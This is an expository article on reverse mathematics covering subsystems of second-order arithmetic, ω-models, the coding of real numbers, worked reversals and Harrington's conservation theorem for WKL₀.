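Logicians usually show that a system does not prove a statement by finding a model in which the axioms hold and the statement fails. An ω-model keeps the ordinary natural numbers, addition and multiplication, but its set variables may range over only some of the sets of natural numbers. ω-models therefore differ only in which sets they contain. If the set variables had to range over all sets of numbers, every system would have essentially the same model, and this method could not separate the systems.

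The standard model of RCA₀ is REC, which contains exactly the computable sets. Recursive comprehension holds in REC because any set that a program can compute from computable sets is computable. REC is the smallest ω-model of RCA₀, since every such model contains all the computable sets.

The corresponding model for ACA₀ is ARITH, which contains exactly the sets that arithmetical formulas define. An arithmetical formula may refer to sets in ARITH, but it remains arithmetical when we replace each of these sets by its arithmetical definition. So ARITH satisfies arithmetical comprehension, and it is the smallest ω-model of ACA₀.

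K belongs to ARITH but not to REC, so RCA₀ does not prove arithmetical comprehension. It does not prove weak König's lemma either, because in 1952 Stephen Kleene found a computable infinite tree with no computable path. Dean and Walsh (2016), in *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic*, describe a construction that gives such a tree. It starts with a list of all the sentences of arithmetic. A sequence of k digits represents a decision about each of the first k sentences, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The sequence belongs to the tree if no proof with fewer than k symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic and these decisions. A program can check this because there are only finitely many such proofs. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the tree is infinite. Any path assigns 1 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves and 0 to every sentence it refutes.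 Kleene showed that no computable set separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones, so REC contains the tree but none of its paths.

Weak König's lemma is weaker than arithmetical comprehension. A theorem that Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972 implies that WKL₀ has an ω-model that doesn't contain the halting set K. However, ω-models can't show that a theorem needs more induction. Their only numbers are the ordinary natural numbers, so induction holds in them for every formula. To separate systems that differ only in induction, logicians need models with nonstandard numbers.

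### From Hilbert and Bernays to Friedman

Simpson's book traces Z₂ to Supplement IV of the second volume of Hilbert and Bernays's *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1939). The supplement develops a substantial part of real analysis in formal systems that describe numbers and functions on numbers. Dean and Walsh think this attribution needs qualification, because none of the supplement's three systems, H, K and L, has an explicit comprehension scheme. Hilbert and Bernays instead introduced new functions and sets by definition and then let the quantifiers range over them. They also suggested that the defined terms could be eliminated, like abbreviations. But full comprehension does more than abbreviate, since it lets a system prove new theorems. Gödel had stated comprehension explicitly in his 1931 paper on incompleteness, and in 1953 Leon Henkin pointed out that it was natural to study subsystems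 with weaker forms of comprehension.

The idea behind ACA₀ is older than the supplement. In *Das Kontinuum* (1918), Hermann Weyl used only sets definable by quantifying over natural numbers. He proved that every Cauchy sequence of real numbers converges, but he could not guarantee that every bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound. Other logicians returned to his approach only in the 1950s, when Andrzej Grzegorczyk and Andrzej Mostowski studied analysis in the model now called ARITH.

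Logicians found classical theorems that fail if only computable objects exist. In 1949 Ernst Specker constructed a computable, increasing and bounded sequence of rational numbers with no computable limit. Friedman turned this construction into a reversal by showing that the existence of limits for all bounded increasing sequences of rational numbers implies arithmetical comprehension. *Some Systems of Second Order Arithmetic and Their Use* (Friedman 1975), his paper from the 1974 congress, includes versions of all five systems.

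The base theory of that paper, RCA, allowed induction for every formula. In 1976 Friedman introduced systems with restricted induction, and RCA₀ first appeared in its present form in a 1983 paper by Friedman, Simpson and Rick Smith. Dean and Walsh report one reason for the restriction. Over RCA₀, induction for all formulas is equivalent to the statement that, for every formula φ and every number x, the numbers below x that satisfy φ form a set. An induction scheme can therefore include a hidden assumption about which sets exist, and reverse mathematics is meant to measure such assumptions.

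The restriction is also essential for a partial realization of Hilbert's program. RCA allows induction for every formula, so it contains all of Peano arithmetic and proves that PRA is consistent. Therefore, no system that includes RCA can be conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences.

### Coding numbers as numbers

To express ordinary mathematics in this language, one has to represent its objects by natural numbers or sets of them. The first step is to code a pair of numbers as a single number. Simpson uses the formula

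$$(m,n)=(m+n)^2+m$$

For example, (2, 3) = 5² + 2 = 27. We can recover the pair from 27 by taking the largest square that does not exceed it, 25 = 5², which gives m + n = 5. The remainder, 2, is m, so n is 5 − 2 = 3. This always works because m is at most m + n, so (m + n)² + m is less than the next square. Some numbers, such as 3, are not codes. The largest square that does not exceed 3 is 1, which would give m + n = 1 and m = 2, but m cannot be greater than m + n.

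A pair (m, n) stands for the integer m − n. Many pairs stand for the same integer; for example, (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), which have the codes 1, 10 and 27, all stand for −1. In RCA₀, the smallest of these codes represents the integer, so the code 1 represents −1, and the code 6, from the pair (2, 0), represents 2.

A rational number is represented by a fraction, coded as a pair with an integer numerator and a positive integer denominator. For −1/2, the codes of −1 and 2 are 1 and 6, and the code of the pair (1, 6) is (1 + 6)² + 1 = 50. Equal fractions can have different codes, and the smallest one represents the rational number. The fraction −2/4 has code 580, so 50 represents −1/2. RCA₀ can define addition, multiplication and order for these codes and prove their usual properties.

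### Coding real numbers and functions

There are more real numbers than natural numbers, so a real number needs a set as its code. In the standard approach, a real number is an infinite sequence of rational numbers q₀, q₁, q₂, … such that, for all n and m,

$$|q_n-q_{n+m}|\le 2^{-n}$$

This means qₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of the real number. For √2, we can take qₙ to be the largest multiple of 2⁻ⁿ whose square is at most 2. The sequence begins 1, 1, 1.25, 1.375, 1.375, 1.40625. The set that codes this sequence contains the code of the pair (n, qₙ) for each n. The rational number 1 has the code 18, so the first two members of the set are (0, 18) = 324 and (1, 18) = 362.

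The fixed rate of convergence is important because without it, a real number could be any Cauchy sequence, whose terms eventually come as close together as one likes but at no fixed rate. RCA₀ could not then prove that every real number is the limit of a rapidly converging sequence. *Representations and the Foundations of Mathematics* (Sanders, 2019) quotes this explanation from Friedman and Simpson.

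Different sequences can represent the same real number. An integer can be represented by its smallest code, but RCA₀ provides no similar way to choose one sequence for each real number. Two sequences x and y therefore count as equal real numbers if their nth terms differ by at most 2⁻ⁿ⁺¹ for every n. RCA₀ has no set of all real numbers, because that would be a set of sets. "For every real number" is short for "for every set that codes a sequence of this kind".

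However, a single set X can code a sequence of sets whose ith set consists of the numbers m such that (i, m) is in X. RCA₀ can therefore state and prove a version of Cantor's theorem in which every sequence of real numbers omits some real number. This holds even in REC, which contains only countably many real numbers, because no computable sequence lists all the computable real numbers.

An arbitrary function from real numbers to real numbers has no code of this kind, but a continuous function does, because approximations determine its values. The code lists records of four rational numbers, a, r, b and s, with r and s positive. A record means that if x is less than r away from a, then f(x) is at most s away from b. For f(x) = x², one record is (1.4, 0.1, 1.97, 0.28), since the squares of numbers between 1.3 and 1.5 lie between 1.69 and 2.25. To calculate f(√2) to a given accuracy, we search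 for a record that applies to √2 and has a small enough s. The records must be consistent with one another but need not cover every real number, so a code can define a function on only part of the line.

### Does coding change the theorems?

Second-order arithmetic codes a continuous function as a list of records, which is not how mathematicians normally think of one. Friedman never regarded second-order arithmetic as final, and he wrote in 1975 that treating continuous functions directly would eventually require variables for objects such as sets of sets. However, he had found that the most important systems with such variables were conservative over systems of second-order arithmetic.

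In his 1988 paper, Simpson answered the objection to coding by arguing that set theory also relies on codes, which are just as arbitrary. For example, set theory usually represents 0 by the empty set and n + 1 by the set containing 0, 1, …, n. He added that logicians could introduce special variables for real numbers and other objects in a conservative extension of the system. Codes would then appear only in the proof that the extension is conservative. He doubted that coding had any important effect on finitistic reduction.

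Sanders tested this by comparing coded theorems with versions about the functions themselves. He used a base theory by Ulrich Kohlenbach that has variables for functions on the real numbers and for functions of higher types. In the language of second-order arithmetic, this theory proves essentially the same theorems as RCA₀.

One of Sanders's examples is Tietze's extension theorem, which says that a continuous function on a closed set C in the interval [0, 1] extends to a continuous function on the whole interval. Here a sequence of points represents C, which consists of all the points that the sequence approaches arbitrarily closely. With coded functions, the theorem is equivalent to ACA₀. With functions themselves, Kohlenbach's base theory proves it. The proof considers two cases:

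- **Every function on the real numbers is continuous.** Then the given function f is already continuous on the whole interval, and needs no extension.
- **Some function on the real numbers is discontinuous.** A discontinuous function makes it possible to decide whether an infinite search will succeed, and this yields arithmetical comprehension. One can then construct a code for f on C and apply the coded theorem.

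One of these cases must hold by classical logic, so the proof does not need to establish which. Sanders obtained similar results for theorems named after Heine and Weierstrass, whose coded versions are equivalent to ACA₀ but whose other versions need only weak König's lemma. Which side of Simpson's boundary these theorems fall on therefore depends on whether they are coded. Sanders concludes that coding can lead logicians to identify the wrong minimal axioms, and that a theorem's foundational status should not depend on such details.

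However, the two versions of Tietze's theorem start from different information. A coded function may have values only on C, whereas a function in Kohlenbach's system has a value everywhere, even if it is continuous only on C. Sanders shows that turning a code on C into a function on the whole interval already requires arithmetical comprehension, and he identifies this as the source of the difference. Tietze stated his theorem in both forms. So the result is good evidence that one informal theorem can have formal versions of very different strength, but it does not show that the coded version is mistaken.

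This problem affects Simpson's main examples in WKL₀ less. Weak König's lemma is enough to prove that every continuous function on [0, 1] has a code, so the WKL₀ theorem that every coded continuous function on [0, 1] is uniformly continuous covers all continuous functions on that interval.

Changing the representation can also make a theorem much harder to prove. A field is formally real if −1 is not a sum of squares in it, and the theorem that every countable formally real field has an ordering is equivalent to WKL₀. This result assumes that a countable field comes with a list of its elements, as every countable set does in second-order arithmetic. The usual definition of countable requires only a way of assigning a different natural number to each element. Sanders reports that under this definition, even the higher-order counterpart of Π¹₁-CA₀ cannot prove the theorem for fields whose elements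 are infinite sequences of numbers.

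## Finding the axioms a theorem needs

With a language, a base theory and a system of codes, logicians can find out which axioms a theorem needs. They usually proceed as follows:

1. State the theorem in the language of second-order arithmetic.
2. Prove it in some subsystem of Z₂. The textbook proof often suggests which one to try.
3. Try to reverse the theorem, by adding it to RCA₀ and deriving the main axiom of that subsystem.
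4. If the reversal fails, look for a proof in a weaker subsystem, and try to reverse the theorem there.

A successful reversal shows that nothing weaker will do, because any system that contains RCA₀ and proves the theorem must also prove the axiom.

### The Ascoli lemma and differential equations

Simpson, in *The Role of Reverse Mathematics*, a section of his 1988 paper, illustrates the procedure with Peano's existence theorem for differential equations. Suppose F(x, y) is defined and continuous near the point (0, 0). The theorem states that the problem

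$$y'=F(x,y),\qquad y(0)=0$$

has a solution on some interval around x = 0. There may be more than one. For example, y′ = 3y^(2/3) has the solutions y = 0 and y = x³.

The textbook proof builds approximate solutions from short straight segments, with slopes given by F. As the segments get shorter, the approximations need not converge, since they may keep switching between different solutions, but the Ascoli lemma provides a subsequence that does. The lemma applies to any sequence of functions on a bounded interval that have a common bound and are equicontinuous, meaning the same limit on how much a function can vary over a short distance holds for all of them.

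ACA₀ proves the Ascoli lemma, so it also proves Peano's theorem. Simpson describes trying to reverse both, which worked for the lemma but not for the theorem. A cleverer attempt might have worked, but the failure was a reason to look for a proof of the theorem in WKL₀. There is one, but it is much harder than the textbook proof because it can't use the Ascoli lemma. In his book, Simpson uses a fixed-point theorem instead. Peano's theorem also implies weak König's lemma over RCA₀, so the two are equivalent. The theorem is therefore finitistically reducible, although the lemma used in its usual proof is not.

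If F also satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast F can change with y, the solution is unique. This version is Picard's theorem, and RCA₀ proves it.

Simpson's book has a similar case from algebra. An ideal of a commutative ring is a subset that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any element of the ring, such as the even numbers among the integers. An ideal smaller than the whole ring is maximal if the only larger ideal is the whole ring. It is prime if, whenever it contains a product, it contains at least one of the factors. Textbooks prove that a ring has a prime ideal by finding a maximal one, which is always prime. But for countable rings, the existence of maximal ideals is equivalent to ACA₀, while the existence of prime ideals is equivalent to WKL₀.

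### A reversal in full

The monotone convergence theorem states that every bounded, increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. The proof in ACA₀ forms the set of rational numbers smaller than some term of the sequence and computes the limit from this set.

For the reversal, we work in RCA₀ and assume the theorem. Let f be a function from natural numbers to natural numbers that never takes the same value twice. We first show that its range, the set of all its values, exists, which RCA₀ alone does not guarantee. To find out whether n is a value of f, a program can compute f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on until n appears, but if n never appears, the search never ends.

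For each k, add up the first k terms of the following kind:

$$c_k=\sum_{i<k}2^{-f(i)}$$

These sums increase with k. Because f never repeats a value, they stay below 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is 2. By the monotone convergence theorem, they have a limit c.

If n is not among the first k values of f but appears later, it adds 2⁻ⁿ to the sum, so c − c_k is at least 2⁻ⁿ. To decide whether n is in the range of f, we therefore look for a k such that c − c_k is less than 2⁻ⁿ. Such a k exists because the sums converge to c. Then n is in the range exactly when it is among the first k values.

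For example, suppose the first four values of f are 3, 0, 5 and 2:

| k | Latest value of f | Amount added | c_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.03125 | 1.15625 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.40625 |

Suppose also that c is within 0.005 of 1.42. Then all later terms add at most 1.425 − 1.40625 = 0.01875. The number 1 would add 0.5 and the number 4 would add 0.0625, so neither is in the range. The number 6 would add only 0.015625, so we need more terms or a better approximation to c to decide whether 6 is in the range.

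RCA₀ can carry out this argument because it gives two descriptions of the range:

- There is an i such that f(i) = n.
- For every k, if c − c_k < 2⁻ⁿ, then f(i) = n for some i < k.

The first is a Σ⁰₁ formula and the second is equivalent to a Π⁰₁ formula. They hold for the same numbers n, so the range exists by recursive comprehension.

We still have to derive comprehension for every arithmetical formula. We start with a Σ⁰₁ formula, "there is an m such that θ(m, n)". A program can list the numbers n that satisfy it by testing every pair (m, n) and leaving out repetitions. If the list is infinite, it is a function like f, and its range is the set we want. If only finitely many numbers satisfy the formula, RCA₀ already proves that they form a set.

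We can then deal with longer formulas one quantifier at a time. Take the formula "there is an m such that, for every k, θ(m, k, n)". Let Y be the set of pairs (m, n) for which some k makes θ(m, k, n) false. Y exists because a Σ⁰₁ formula defines it. The original formula is then equivalent to "there is an m such that (m, n) is not in Y", which is a Σ⁰₁ formula that refers to Y. Repeating this step gives every instance of arithmetical comprehension.

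Specker's computable sequence with no computable limit comes from the same construction. Let f list the programs in the halting set K in the order that a simulation finds they halt. The sums are then computable, but their limit is not, since anyone who knew it could decide which programs belong to K. Specker's example shows that RCA₀ does not prove the monotone convergence theorem, and the reversal also shows how much must be added to RCA₀ to prove it. Eastaugh observes that many reversals work by carrying out the construction of a computable counterexample inside the base theory.

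The reversal of the Ascoli lemma now takes one more step. We treat each c_k as a constant function. These functions have a common bound and none of them varies, so the lemma gives a convergent subsequence. Since the numbers c_k are increasing, the whole sequence converges to the same limit.

### From Heine–Borel to weak König's lemma

The Heine–Borel theorem states that if a sequence of open intervals covers [0, 1], then finitely many of them cover it. WKL₀ proves this by repeatedly halving [0, 1], with 0 for the left half and 1 for the right, so that each finite 0–1 sequence stands for a smaller interval. A sequence of k digits goes in a tree if the first k open intervals do not cover its small interval. If no finite number of open intervals covered [0, 1], the tree would be infinite, and by weak König's lemma it would have a path. The small intervals along the path would shrink to a point.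 One of the open intervals contains that point, so it also contains all sufficiently small intervals along the path. The sequences for those intervals therefore cannot be in the tree, which is a contradiction.

To reverse the theorem, we match sequences with intervals differently. We cut [0, 1] into thirds, assign the left third to 0 and the right third to 1, and keep dividing each assigned interval in the same way. For example, 0 corresponds to [0, 1/3] and 01 to [2/9, 1/3]. Each infinite sequence leads to a single point. These points form the Cantor set, and every other point of [0, 1] lies in one of the open middle thirds that we left out.

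Let T be a tree with no path. We use the Heine–Borel theorem to show that T is finite. Since T has no path, every infinite sequence has an initial segment outside T, so the intervals assigned to sequences outside T cover the Cantor set. We can widen each of these intervals slightly to make it open without adding any points of the Cantor set. The widened intervals and the open middle thirds together cover [0, 1].

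By the Heine–Borel theorem, finitely many of these open intervals are enough. Let k be the length of the longest sequence whose interval is among them. Take any sequence of k digits and extend it with zeros forever. This leads to a point of the Cantor set, which can't lie in a middle third, so it lies in the interval of some sequence outside T with at most k digits. The original sequence extends that one, so it is outside T too. Hence T contains no sequence of length k, so T is finite. An infinite tree must therefore have a path, which is weak König's lemma.

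### Showing that the systems differ

These reversals separate theorems because RCA₀, WKL₀ and ACA₀ have different strengths. Kleene's tree separates RCA₀ from WKL₀. The tree can be built from sentences of arithmetic, but the version built from programs is simpler. Programs and the digits of each sequence are numbered from 0. A sequence of k digits belongs to the tree unless, for some n below k, program n outputs digit n of the sequence within k steps when its input is n.

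A computer can check whether a given sequence belongs to the tree. The tree is infinite, because for every length we can choose each digit to differ from any output that has appeared so far. A path must differ, at every place n, from whatever program n outputs on input n. If program e computed the path, its output on input e would be digit e of the path, but that digit must differ from that output. So this tree, like Kleene's, has no computable path, and weak König's lemma fails in REC, the ω-model of computable sets.

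If we apply the Heine–Borel construction to this tree, we get a computable sequence of open intervals that covers every computable number in [0, 1], but no finite number of them covers [0, 1]. Georg Kreisel and Daniel Lacombe described another such covering in 1957, in which the intervals cover a set of total length less than 1.

The ω-model of WKL₀ that omits K, which separates WKL₀ from ACA₀, comes from Jockusch and Soare's low basis theorem. The theorem states that every infinite computable tree of 0–1 sequences has a low path. A set P is low if K is enough to decide which programs stop when they can look up which numbers are in P.

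We construct the path by going through the programs that can read an infinite sequence of digits and shrinking the tree where possible. For each program, we take the sequences σ in the current tree for which the program, reading σ, has not stopped after as many steps as σ has digits. These sequences also form a tree.

- **If the new tree is infinite,** replace the current tree with it. The program will then never stop when it consults a path through the tree.
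- **If the new tree is finite,** keep the current tree. The program will then stop whichever path it consults.

K is enough to decide which case applies, because a tree is finite exactly when a search for a length at which it has no sequences succeeds. The trees are infinite and each contains the next, so some path P lies in all of them. K is therefore enough to decide which programs stop when given access to P.

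A low set cannot compute K. If it could, K would compute which programs halt when they use K as an oracle, and Turing's argument about the halting problem rules this out. We then repeat the construction for trees computable from P, choosing each new path so that it and the earlier paths are low in combination, and ordering the steps so that every tree that appears eventually gets a path. The sets computable from finitely many of these paths form an ω-model of WKL₀. All of these sets are low, so K is not among them.

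### Small changes to a statement

Which of these systems a theorem needs can depend on a detail in its statement. Suppose a tree's sequences may contain any natural numbers, but each sequence has at most two one-step extensions in the tree. Simpson reports that König's lemma for such trees is equivalent to ACA₀, even though these trees branch no more than trees of 0s and 1s.

To see why, let f again be a function that never repeats a value. Consider sequences in which entry n is either 0, meaning that n is not in the range of f, or i + 1, meaning that f(i) = n. The tree contains such a sequence of length k if all its nonzero entries are correct and none of the values f(0), …, f(k − 1) has entry 0. Each sequence has at most two one-entry extensions, because at most one nonzero value is correct for the next entry. The tree contains a sequence of every length. If a path had 0 as entry n but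 f(i) = n for some i, its initial segments longer than both i and n would not be in the tree. The nonzero entries of a path therefore mark exactly the range of f.

Here i can be arbitrarily large, so a finite search may fail to find one of the two branches. If the tree comes with a bound on the size of each entry, König's lemma is again equivalent to weak König's lemma.

### When the procedure gives no clear answer

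If RCA₀ already proves a theorem, a reversal over RCA₀ can't show which axioms the theorem needs. For example, RCA₀ proves the intermediate value theorem, which implies that a continuous function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1 is zero somewhere in between. If the function isn't zero at any rational number, its sign at each rational midpoint is computable, so we can compute a zero by repeatedly halving the interval. To find out which axioms this theorem needs, one would have to use a weaker base theory.

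In 1872, Richard Dedekind derived his principle of continuity for the real numbers from the monotone convergence theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a striking anticipation of reversals. But Dedekind had no formal base theory, so he could not show that the equivalence was nontrivial.

Other theorems are neither provable in RCA₀ nor equivalent to any of the other four systems. The best-known is Ramsey's theorem for pairs. It states that if every pair of natural numbers is coloured either red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. For example, if pairs with an even sum are red and pairs with an odd sum are blue, the even numbers form such a set.

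For triples, quadruples or sets of any fixed larger size, the corresponding theorem is equivalent to ACA₀. ACA₀ also proves the theorem for pairs, but four results show that the theorem does not fit the classification:

- RCA₀ does not prove it (Ernst Specker, 1971).
- WKL₀ does not prove it (Carl Jockusch, 1972).
- Over RCA₀, it does not imply arithmetical comprehension (David Seetapun and Theodore Slaman, 1995).
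- Over RCA₀, it does not imply weak König's lemma (Jiayi Liu, 2012).

According to *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016), the last question had been open for two decades. Liu answers it in *RT²₂ does not imply WKL₀* (2016) by constructing an ω-model that satisfies Ramsey's theorem for pairs but contains no path through a tree like Kleene's. The construction starts with the computable sets. For each colouring in the model, Liu adds an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour, then adds everything computable from the sets collected so far. This creates new colourings, which need sets of their own. The difficulty is to continue forever without making a path through the tree computable from the collected sets.

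Liu handles each colouring in two stages. In the first, Liu finds an infinite set on which the colouring is stable, meaning that for each n, the pairs {n, m} all have the same colour once m is large enough. The second stage uses the set A of numbers whose eventual colour is red. Given an infinite subset G of A, one can start with any member of G and keep adding larger members that form red pairs with all the earlier choices, because each earlier choice forms red pairs with all sufficiently large numbers. An infinite set of numbers outside A works in the same way for blue.

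The main theorem of Liu's paper shows that the second stage can be carried out without making a path computable. If a set C does not compute a path, then for any set A there is an infinite set G, either contained in A or disjoint from it, such that C and G together do not compute a path.

In the proof, Liu considers programs in pairs. The first program in each pair is meant to compute a path from numbers inside A, and the second from numbers outside A. Liu only needs to make at least one program in every pair fail. If some program for the inside succeeded, every program for the outside would have to fail, because each of them is paired with it.

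Sometimes Liu can choose finitely many numbers for G that make one of the programs output a digit that no path can have. Otherwise, Liu finds three finite lists of digits, any two of which have different digits at some position. Each list comes with a division of the natural numbers into a left part and a right part. The first program never contradicts the list as long as it uses only numbers on the left, and the same holds for the second program and numbers on the right. Every number is on the same side in at least two of the three divisions, so Liu can restrict G to numbers that are all on the same side in the same two divisions, for instance on the left in the first two. The first program then can't contradict either of those two lists. Since they have different digits at some position, the program never outputs a digit for that position and does not compute a path.

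Other theorems besides Ramsey's theorem for pairs also fall outside the five main systems. *Somewhere over the rainbow Ramsey theorem for pairs* (2015) notes that studying a new theorem of this type often leads to a new subsystem. Logicians have collected many such principles between RCA₀ and ACA₀ in what they call the Reverse Mathematics Zoo. Still, Eastaugh's *Review of John Stillwell, Reverse Mathematics* (2019) reports that the vast majority of the many hundreds of theorems studied belong to one of the five main systems.

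In one sense the procedure always has an answer, since RCA₀ plus a theorem is the weakest extension of RCA₀ that proves it. But for Ramsey's theorem for pairs, that system's relation to finitary reasoning was not already known. Determining whether the theorem is finitistically reducible therefore requires separate conservation results. *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors* (2016) continues the long series of studies that includes these results.

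### What a reversal shows

Simpson describes a reversal as showing which set existence axioms a theorem needs, meaning the weakest axioms that suffice to prove it. Someone who accepts all of set theory can still ask how little of it a theorem needs.

The description fits ACA₀ well, because arithmetical comprehension specifies which sets exist. It is harder to apply to weak König's lemma, which guarantees a path without specifying one. Eastaugh has proved that no selection of instances of arithmetical comprehension is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA₀. This also follows from the fact, given in Simpson's book, that the only sets common to all ω-models of WKL₀ are the computable ones. Suppose some instances of comprehension were equivalent to weak König's lemma. Any set they defined from computable sets would belong to every ω-model of WKL₀, so it would be computable. The instances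 would then hold in REC, so weak König's lemma would hold there too, but it does not.

Denis Hirschfeldt, in a 2014 book that Eastaugh discusses, argues that a reversal reveals a theorem's combinatorial core, a combinatorial principle that every proof of the theorem depends on, even if the proof never mentions it. His example is Lindenbaum's lemma, which states that every consistent set of sentences has a consistent extension that decides every sentence. The standard proof takes a path through a tree of decisions about sentences, much like Kleene's, so weak König's lemma is easy to recognize. It is much harder to see in a textbook proof of Peano's theorem, so a reversal is more informative there. However, equivalent theorems need not mean the same thing to the people who use them. König's lemma and the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has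 a convergent subsequence, are both equivalent to ACA₀, but Eastaugh points out that an analyst would hardly say they have the same content.

Eastaugh's own account, which builds on work by Kreisel, Richard Shore and others, treats the axioms as closure conditions. A closure condition states that if a collection contains certain sets, it must also contain others. An ω-model of RCA₀ contains everything computable from its members. An ω-model of WKL₀ must also contain a path through each of its infinite 0–1 trees, though the condition doesn't specify which path. An ω-model of ACA₀ must contain, for each of its members, the halting set for programs that can consult that member. In Eastaugh's view, existence, combinatorics and computation are three aspects of the same phenomenon. The reversals also show that the Heine–Borel theorem needs weaker axioms than the completeness of the real numbers,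 which mathematicians historically used to prove it. Heine–Borel is equivalent to WKL₀, whereas completeness, in the form of the monotone convergence theorem, is equivalent to ACA₀.

A theorem may also need induction that closure conditions on ω-models do not capture. ACA₀ proves Ramsey's theorem for sets of each fixed size, but Simpson notes that it lacks the induction needed to prove the single statement covering all sizes. That statement is still true in every ω-model of ACA₀, because the only numbers in these models are the ordinary natural numbers. Adding it as an axiom would therefore strengthen ACA₀ without imposing any new closure condition on its ω-models.

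## Proving that a stronger system has no new finitary consequences

The Heine–Borel theorem and Peano's existence theorem are both equivalent to weak König's lemma. They are therefore finitistically reducible if WKL₀ proves no Π⁰₁ sentence that PRA cannot already prove. In 1976 Friedman announced a stronger result: WKL₀ is conservative over PRA even for Π⁰₂ sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this result from three theorems, each of which compares two neighbouring systems:

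| Stronger system | Weaker system | Sentences for which it is conservative | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WKL₀ | RCA₀ | "For every set X, θ(X)", where θ has no set quantifiers | Leo Harrington, 1977 |
| RCA₀ | IΣ₁ | All sentences about numbers alone | Harvey Friedman, 1976 |
| IΣ₁ | PRA | Π⁰₂ sentences | Charles Parsons, 1970 |

IΣ₁ is first-order arithmetic with induction only for Σ₁ formulas, which are Σ⁰₁ formulas without set variables. IΣ₁ can define every primitive recursive function, so PRA is in effect a part of it. A Π⁰₂ sentence has no set variables, so all three theorems apply to it. If WKL₀ proves the sentence, then so does RCA₀, therefore IΣ₁, and therefore PRA.

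### Adding sets without adding numbers

To prove Harrington's theorem, we show that if RCA₀ cannot prove a sentence σ about numbers, then neither can WKL₀. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if RCA₀ does not prove σ, then σ is false in some countable model of RCA₀. This model consists of a collection M of numbers and a collection S of sets of those numbers.

Suppose we can add sets to S until every infinite 0–1 tree has a path, while leaving M unchanged and keeping the axioms of RCA₀ true. The result is a model of WKL₀. The quantifiers in σ range over M, which is unchanged, so σ is still false and WKL₀ does not prove it. *The reverse mathematics of the pigeonhole hierarchy* (2024) explains that logicians use this approach for many conservation theorems.

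The argument also works for a sentence of the form "for every set X, θ(X)", where θ has no set quantifiers. If the sentence is false in the original model, some set A in S is a counterexample. A remains a counterexample after we add sets, because the truth of θ(A) depends only on A and the numbers. But a sentence of the form "for every set X there is a set Y", such as weak König's lemma, can change from false to true, since we may have added the missing Y.

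If σ is true of the ordinary natural numbers but false in M, then M must also contain other numbers. These nonstandard numbers satisfy the same axioms as the ordinary ones but are larger than all of them.

If M has nonstandard numbers, adding a path can break Σ⁰₁ induction. Let the tree contain every finite 0–1 sequence, so that any path is allowed. Because M is countable, we can choose numbers m₀ < m₁ < m₂ < … that eventually exceed any given member of M. Take the path with 1s at these places and 0s everywhere else, and consider the statement "the path contains at least n 1s". This statement is Σ⁰₁ because, if it is true, some finite part of the path confirms it. It holds for 0, and whenever it holds for n it also holds for n + 1, because there is always another 1. But each initial segment of the path contains only an ordinary finite number of 1s, so the statement is false for every nonstandard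 n, and Σ⁰₁ induction would fail if we added this path.

The lecture slides *A quantifier elimination theorem for Weak König's Lemma with a negated induction* (Kołodziejczyk 2023) identify preserving Σ⁰₁ induction as the main difficulty of the proof.

### Choosing a generic path

Harrington chose the path by forcing, which Paul Cohen had invented for set theory in 1963 and Jockusch and Soare had adapted to trees. Let T be an infinite 0–1 tree in S. We approximate a path G through T by a sequence of infinite subtrees of T, each belonging to S and contained in the one before. G lies in all of them, and smaller subtrees have fewer paths, so each step narrows down what G can be.

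The subtrees have to meet certain requirements. A requirement is acceptable if every infinite subtree in S contains an infinite subtree in S that meets it, so we can satisfy it whatever we have chosen so far. Only countably many requirements are definable in the language of the model, because the model is countable, so we can list them all and satisfy them one by one. A path chosen this way is called generic.

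For each k in M, one requirement is that the subtree contain only one sequence of length k, which fixes the first k digits of G. To satisfy it, we choose a sequence of length k with infinitely many extensions in the current tree and discard everything incompatible with it. Such a sequence must exist, because if every sequence of length k had only finitely many extensions, each would have a level at which its extensions had run out. The tree would then be empty at the highest of these levels, so it would be finite.

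If k is nonstandard, finding the highest level requires some induction. Freund and Uftring (2024) explain in *More conservativity for weak König's lemma* why RCA₀ has enough. A 0–1 tree is finite exactly when one of its levels is empty, which is a Σ⁰₁ statement, whereas finiteness is a more complex condition for sets in general.

### Why induction survives

Let φ(a, G) be a Σ⁰₁ statement about a number a and the path G. If it is true, some finite initial segment of G confirms it. For a given number b, we look for a subtree that settles φ(a, G) for every a up to b. This means that for each a, one of the following holds:

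- **No sequence in the subtree confirms the statement.** Then φ(a, G) is false for every path G through the subtree.
- **At some length k, every sequence in the subtree has an initial segment that confirms the statement.** Then φ(a, G) is true for every path G through the subtree.

We can find such a subtree in almost the same way as the low path in the low basis theorem. For each a from 0 to b, we check whether the tree would still be infinite if we removed all sequences with an initial segment that confirms φ for a. If so, we remove them. Otherwise, we leave the tree alone, and φ(a, G) will be true.

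If b is nonstandard, however, we can't make these decisions one after another. The model has to contain the resulting subtree, but no program can decide in general whether a tree is infinite. Tanaka (2025), in *Topics in Applied Math*, solves this by considering every possible list of decisions together. Each list is a sequence of b + 1 digits, with 0 for "remove" and 1 for "leave alone", and produces a subtree. RCA₀ proves that for any Σ⁰₁ formula, the numbers below a given bound that satisfy it form a set. The lists that produce a finite tree therefore form a set, and so do the lists that produce an infinite one.

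The list of all 1s produces an infinite tree, since it removes nothing. We take the first list in dictionary order that produces an infinite tree. If its digit for a is 0, no sequence in the subtree confirms φ for a. If its digit for a is 1, removing the confirming sequences at that point would have left a finite tree, because otherwise changing that digit to 0 and all later digits to 1 would give an earlier list that also produces an infinite tree.

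For example, if b = 1, the possible lists are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose 00 and 01 produce finite trees and 10 produces an infinite one. We choose 10, so φ(0, G) is true and φ(1, G) is false.

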